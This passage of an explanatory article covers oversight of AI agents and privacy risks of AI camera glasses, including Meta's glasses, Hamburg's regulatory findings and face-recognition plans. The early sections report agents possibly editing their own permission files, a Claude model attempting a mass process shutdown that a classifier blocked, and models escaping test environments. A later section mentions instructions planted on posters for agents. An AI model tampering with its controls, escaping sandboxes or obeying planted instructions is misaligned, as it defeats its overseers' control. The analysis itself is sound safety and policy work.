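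The agent must also be unable to disable the controls that limit it. Nadella cites a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. OpenClaw stores each device's approval rules in a file on that device, and an agent that can run any command there could probably edit the file. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against agents changing their own permission settings, which suggests the company takes this possibility seriously.

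A person also has to notice the problem in time. If an agent acts every three seconds and its owner needs a minute to react, the agent will take 20 more actions before the owner stops it. Sometimes a single action is enough to cause harm. Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of Anthropic's computing system, and the classifier caught the command before it ran. A person stopping Claude manually would probably have been too late.

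Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving a hotel booking to another date and the owner stops it after it cancels the old booking but before it makes the new one, the guest has no room. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent make the new booking first, and by keeping a log that shows the owner which steps the agent has finished. Nadella wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, mainly so that people can establish what happened without relying on the model's account, but these records would also help the owner see which steps were finished.

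Anthropic has built an automatic safeguard for its own tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the safeguard blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This stops the model without waiting for a person to react, but it also ends some harmless tasks when the classifier is wrong.

Nadella aimed his proposal at companies, which can have staff on duty to use the brake. At home, the authorised person is usually the owner, who may be asleep while the assistant reads the morning's email. The owner could set the assistant's access to expire every evening, but would then lose the work it does overnight.

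## Camera glasses: input without a typed request

AI glasses can start from whatever is in front of the wearer, whereas even an assistant that works overnight starts from a task its owner gave it. The glasses' cameras and microphones pick up bystanders, who haven't accepted any terms of use and may not know that an AI model is involved.

Meta makes most of these glasses, in partnership with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. According to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), the research firm Omdia found that manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier. Meta accounted for 3.4 million of them. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reported in October that sales of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses grew more slowly in the third quarter.

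Other companies are about to enter the market. As of October, Google planned to launch glasses with its Gemini model by the end of the year. In September, Meta announced more devices, including aviator-style Ray-Bans (Holt, 2026, *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026*) and a keychain gadget called the Muse Charm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the Muse Charm as a surprise.

### From the hotel lobby to the model

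Suppose a guest at a hotel reception desk says, "Hey Meta, what does that sign say about cancelling?" The glasses have to keep listening for the wake phrase, "Hey Meta", which starts the recording. They photograph the desk and send the picture and the speech to the Meta AI app on the guest's phone. The app sends both to Meta's servers, where an AI model writes an answer, and the glasses read it aloud. Some versions of the glasses can also display the answer in the lens.

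PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes a 53-page report by Hamburg's data protection authority, which took apart a first-generation pair of the glasses and monitored the app. The wake phrase worked almost only for the wearer, probably because of how the five microphones are arranged. Similar words such as "metamorphosis" occasionally triggered a recording, but the system usually detected the mistake and stopped.

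The wearer therefore has fairly good control over when a recording starts, but much less over who is in it. The photo of the sign may also show the receptionist and another guest's open passport. An input classifier wouldn't flag the question. It could check the picture for nudity, but not whether the receptionist had agreed to be photographed. An output check could stop the model from naming her, but by then Meta would already have her picture, and some of the harm to a bystander may come from the recording itself.

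Meta began testing a continuous mode, Live AI, in late 2024. During a session, the camera supplies video continuously, and the wearer can ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake phrase. Someone who crosses a lobby in this mode may record everyone they pass, even if they ask nothing about those people. As with live speech, safety checks have to keep pace with continuous input.

Agents used through camera glasses can also pose risks in physical spaces. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, report that Meta's agent Muse can hold live video chats, book reservations and order groceries. A stranger could plant instructions for such an agent on a poster, just as on a web page, and the same limits on the agent's actions would help in both cases.

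### What bystanders can see

Bystanders depend mostly on a small light on the front of the frame to tell when the camera is in use. On the first-generation glasses, it flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo, but only glows dimly when the wearer asks the AI about something in view. The second generation has a clearer signal for video, but its light doesn't come on for these questions. The receptionist would therefore see a faint glow or nothing, depending on the generation.

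Hamburg's investigators found the lights practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, they were noticeable only to people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame. Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) points out in *Smart glasses* that even someone who notices the light may not realise that an AI system will analyse the picture.

The camera is supposed to switch off if somebody covers the light, but the investigators found ways around this safeguard. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that some people also physically disable the light to film in secret. The light is therefore least reliable with the wearers who pose the greatest risk.

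Many people seem willing to use smart glasses but don't want others to record them with a pair. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the industry association Bitkom, cites a representative German survey in which 43% of respondents had used smart glasses or would like to, while 76% didn't want other people to record them with such glasses. These shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must be in both groups.

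### What stays after the answer

The app keeps a log of voice commands and the text of the model's answers. To erase everything, a wearer has to clear both the chat history and a separate voice activity log. Withdrawing consent to store voice recordings stops new ones from being saved but does not delete old ones.

People may also see some of the material. In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contract workers in Kenya who label data for Meta's AI had seen intimate footage from the glasses.

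In the EU, Meta trains its models on people's interactions with its AI unless they object. Bystanders can object too, but the Hamburg report found that their procedure is much more cumbersome than the wearer's and doesn't apply to data Meta has already used. They also have to know they were recorded, and the receptionist has no account where she could see or delete her picture.

### Why one refusal doesn't control the chain

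When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read images in 2023, it trained the model to refuse to identify people from their faces. This protects strangers from a user who uploads their photo and asks for a name, but the user can still try the same photo in other software.

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that camera glasses could be used to identify people and find their personal details. One of them wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses and streamed video to a computer, where a program picked out faces. A face search engine found other photos of the same people on public web pages. The students used a language model to work out a name and other details from those pages, and people-search sites to find information such as home addresses. The results appeared on a phone. The students didn't release their code, and they published instructions for how people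 could remove themselves from some of the databases.

The language model in this chain only had to read web pages, an ordinary task. A rule against identifying faces would not have applied, because the search engine had already matched the face. Meta's own assistant could not have prevented this by refusing such requests, because the students used the glasses only as a camera. The search engine was the best place for a control, because without a match the language model would have had no pages to read.

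### Meta's plans for face recognition

Meta has worked on its own system, NameTag, which would alert wearers when it recognised someone. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the unreleased software was in the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code had been there since January and that the system could store unrecognised faces on the phone.

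Meta removed the code a day after the report and told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory. BHRRC's *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code* recounts that in April, more than 70 advocacy groups had asked the company to scrap NameTag because stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers. Meta had replied that its competitors offered this kind of product but Meta did not.

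The Hamburg investigators found database tables for faces in the app, but the tables were empty and no face recognition was running. WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reported that people could trigger the feature manually. PPC Land suggests the findings differ because the investigators tested a different version of the software.

In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring face identification (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said the aim was to identify people the wearer already knows, without a global database of faces.

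That limit would help, but recognising friends still requires scanning strangers. The software can't tell that a passer-by is a stranger until it has converted the face into a biometric signature, a set of numbers that describes it, and compared this with the saved ones. Suppose each comparison wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 times. With 200 saved faces, the chance that a stranger gets a friend's name is

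1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

A wearer who passes 500 strangers in a day would then hear roughly ten wrong names. With a million saved faces, almost every stranger would produce a false match. A real product could require a closer match, but it would then fail to recognize more friends.

A short list is therefore more accurate and less intrusive than a global database. But it does not protect people who are avoiding someone they know, such as an abusive former partner who has saved their face. Meta could require friends to agree before the wearer adds them, but it has no practical way to ask every passer-by.

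### Blind and low-vision users

Bosworth says that blind people's most common request to Meta is to know who is in the room with them. People with memory problems after brain injuries also want to know who they are talking to and how they know that person. Meta has a commercial interest in presenting the feature this way, but the need is real. A blind person in a café may not know which friends are there until they speak.

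OpenAI's 2023 system card for image-reading GPT-4 gives some evidence of demand for descriptions in general. The company tested the model with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. By that September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Some also wanted to know what the people around them looked like. These numbers show that people found the tool worth using, but they don't measure its accuracy. Be My Eyes warned testers not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the street. Blind wearers may have no easy way to catch errors that a sighted wearer might notice at once.

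Glasses are easier to use than a phone for someone already holding a cane or a guide dog's harness. In July 2026, Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland. The donation gives people access to the glasses but doesn't show whether they help people travel, shop or read their post without assistance. Researchers could use the programme to measure this.

The Hamburg report accepts that a visually impaired wearer's need for help may sometimes outweigh a bystander's interest in not being recorded. It notes that a cane, armband or guide dog often makes such wearers recognisable. It doesn't give them a general exemption, so each case would need its own assessment.

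### Whom each control protects

| Control | Whom it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light or sound | Bystanders who notice it in time to object or move away | Daylight hides the light, and a wearer can disable it |
| Processing on the device | Wearers and bystanders, from the company and anyone who breaks into its servers | The wearer still gets the result |
| Short retention | Wearers and bystanders, from later leaks, searches and training | A copy survives in another log or on social media |
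| Refusal to identify | Strangers, from people who use only that assistant | Other software identifies the face |
| Limits by place | People in places such as schools, clinics and changing rooms | Staff mistake the glasses for ordinary ones |

Processing on the device mainly keeps data away from the company. NameTag stored unrecognised faces on the wearer's phone, which would have done little to protect someone the wearer was following. Meta's software also covers faces with a circle before storing some images locally. This helps bystanders more, because the stored copy doesn't give the wearer a clear picture of them.

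A sound would reach people who aren't looking at the wearer, including blind bystanders, but it would be a nuisance if it played every time the wearer asked the AI a question. Restricting where the glasses can be used also affects people who depend on them. Some pairs have prescription lenses, so a museum that bans them may leave a visitor unable to see the exhibits, and a blind visitor may lose the only description available.

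### Who has to ask for consent

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to purely personal activities, such as filming a family birthday. The Hamburg report interprets this exemption narrowly. Under that reading, a wearer who has the AI analyse strangers on a train is responsible for the strangers' data and needs a legal basis, such as consent. Because the glasses' light is too easy to miss, the wearer would also have to announce the recording or wear a visible sign. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the law will generally not allow wearers to record people beyond close family and friends.

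According to the report, if AI training is switched on, Meta and the wearer are jointly responsible for bystanders' data and will usually have no legal basis for the training. Few buyers are likely to realise that leaving a default setting unchanged could make them jointly responsible.

In October, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that manufacturers and AI providers responsible for processing data should not rely on wearers to inform bystanders for them. The board also encouraged clearer signals, blurring of bystanders and limits on continuous recording. Manufacturers are better placed to make these changes because wearers can't redesign the glasses.

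Germany bans cameras disguised as everyday objects, and its authorities disagree about whether the light on camera glasses is noticeable enough to keep them legal. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported that the Federal Network Agency, which can order a sales ban, considers the light noticeable enough, while Hamburg's commissioner does not. In August, the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for a ban on sales of one second-generation model. In November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued the seller of the Ray-Ban glasses and started proceedings against Meta, according to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026).

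Norway's government said on 5 October that it would propose a temporary ban on camera glasses in places including parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities, but gave no date for the bill. Australia's government has proposed restricting them in federal workplaces and public service offices.

According to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), EU member states back changes to the GDPR that could make it easier to train AI on recordings, although Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common approach to the risks of smart glasses. The changes would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training and remove people's unconditional right to object. Hamburg rejected legitimate interest as a basis for training on bystanders' data, partly because bystanders have no relationship with Meta and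 no real chance to object beforehand. The changes would strengthen Meta's legal position but would not make it easier for the receptionist to find out that she is in the picture.
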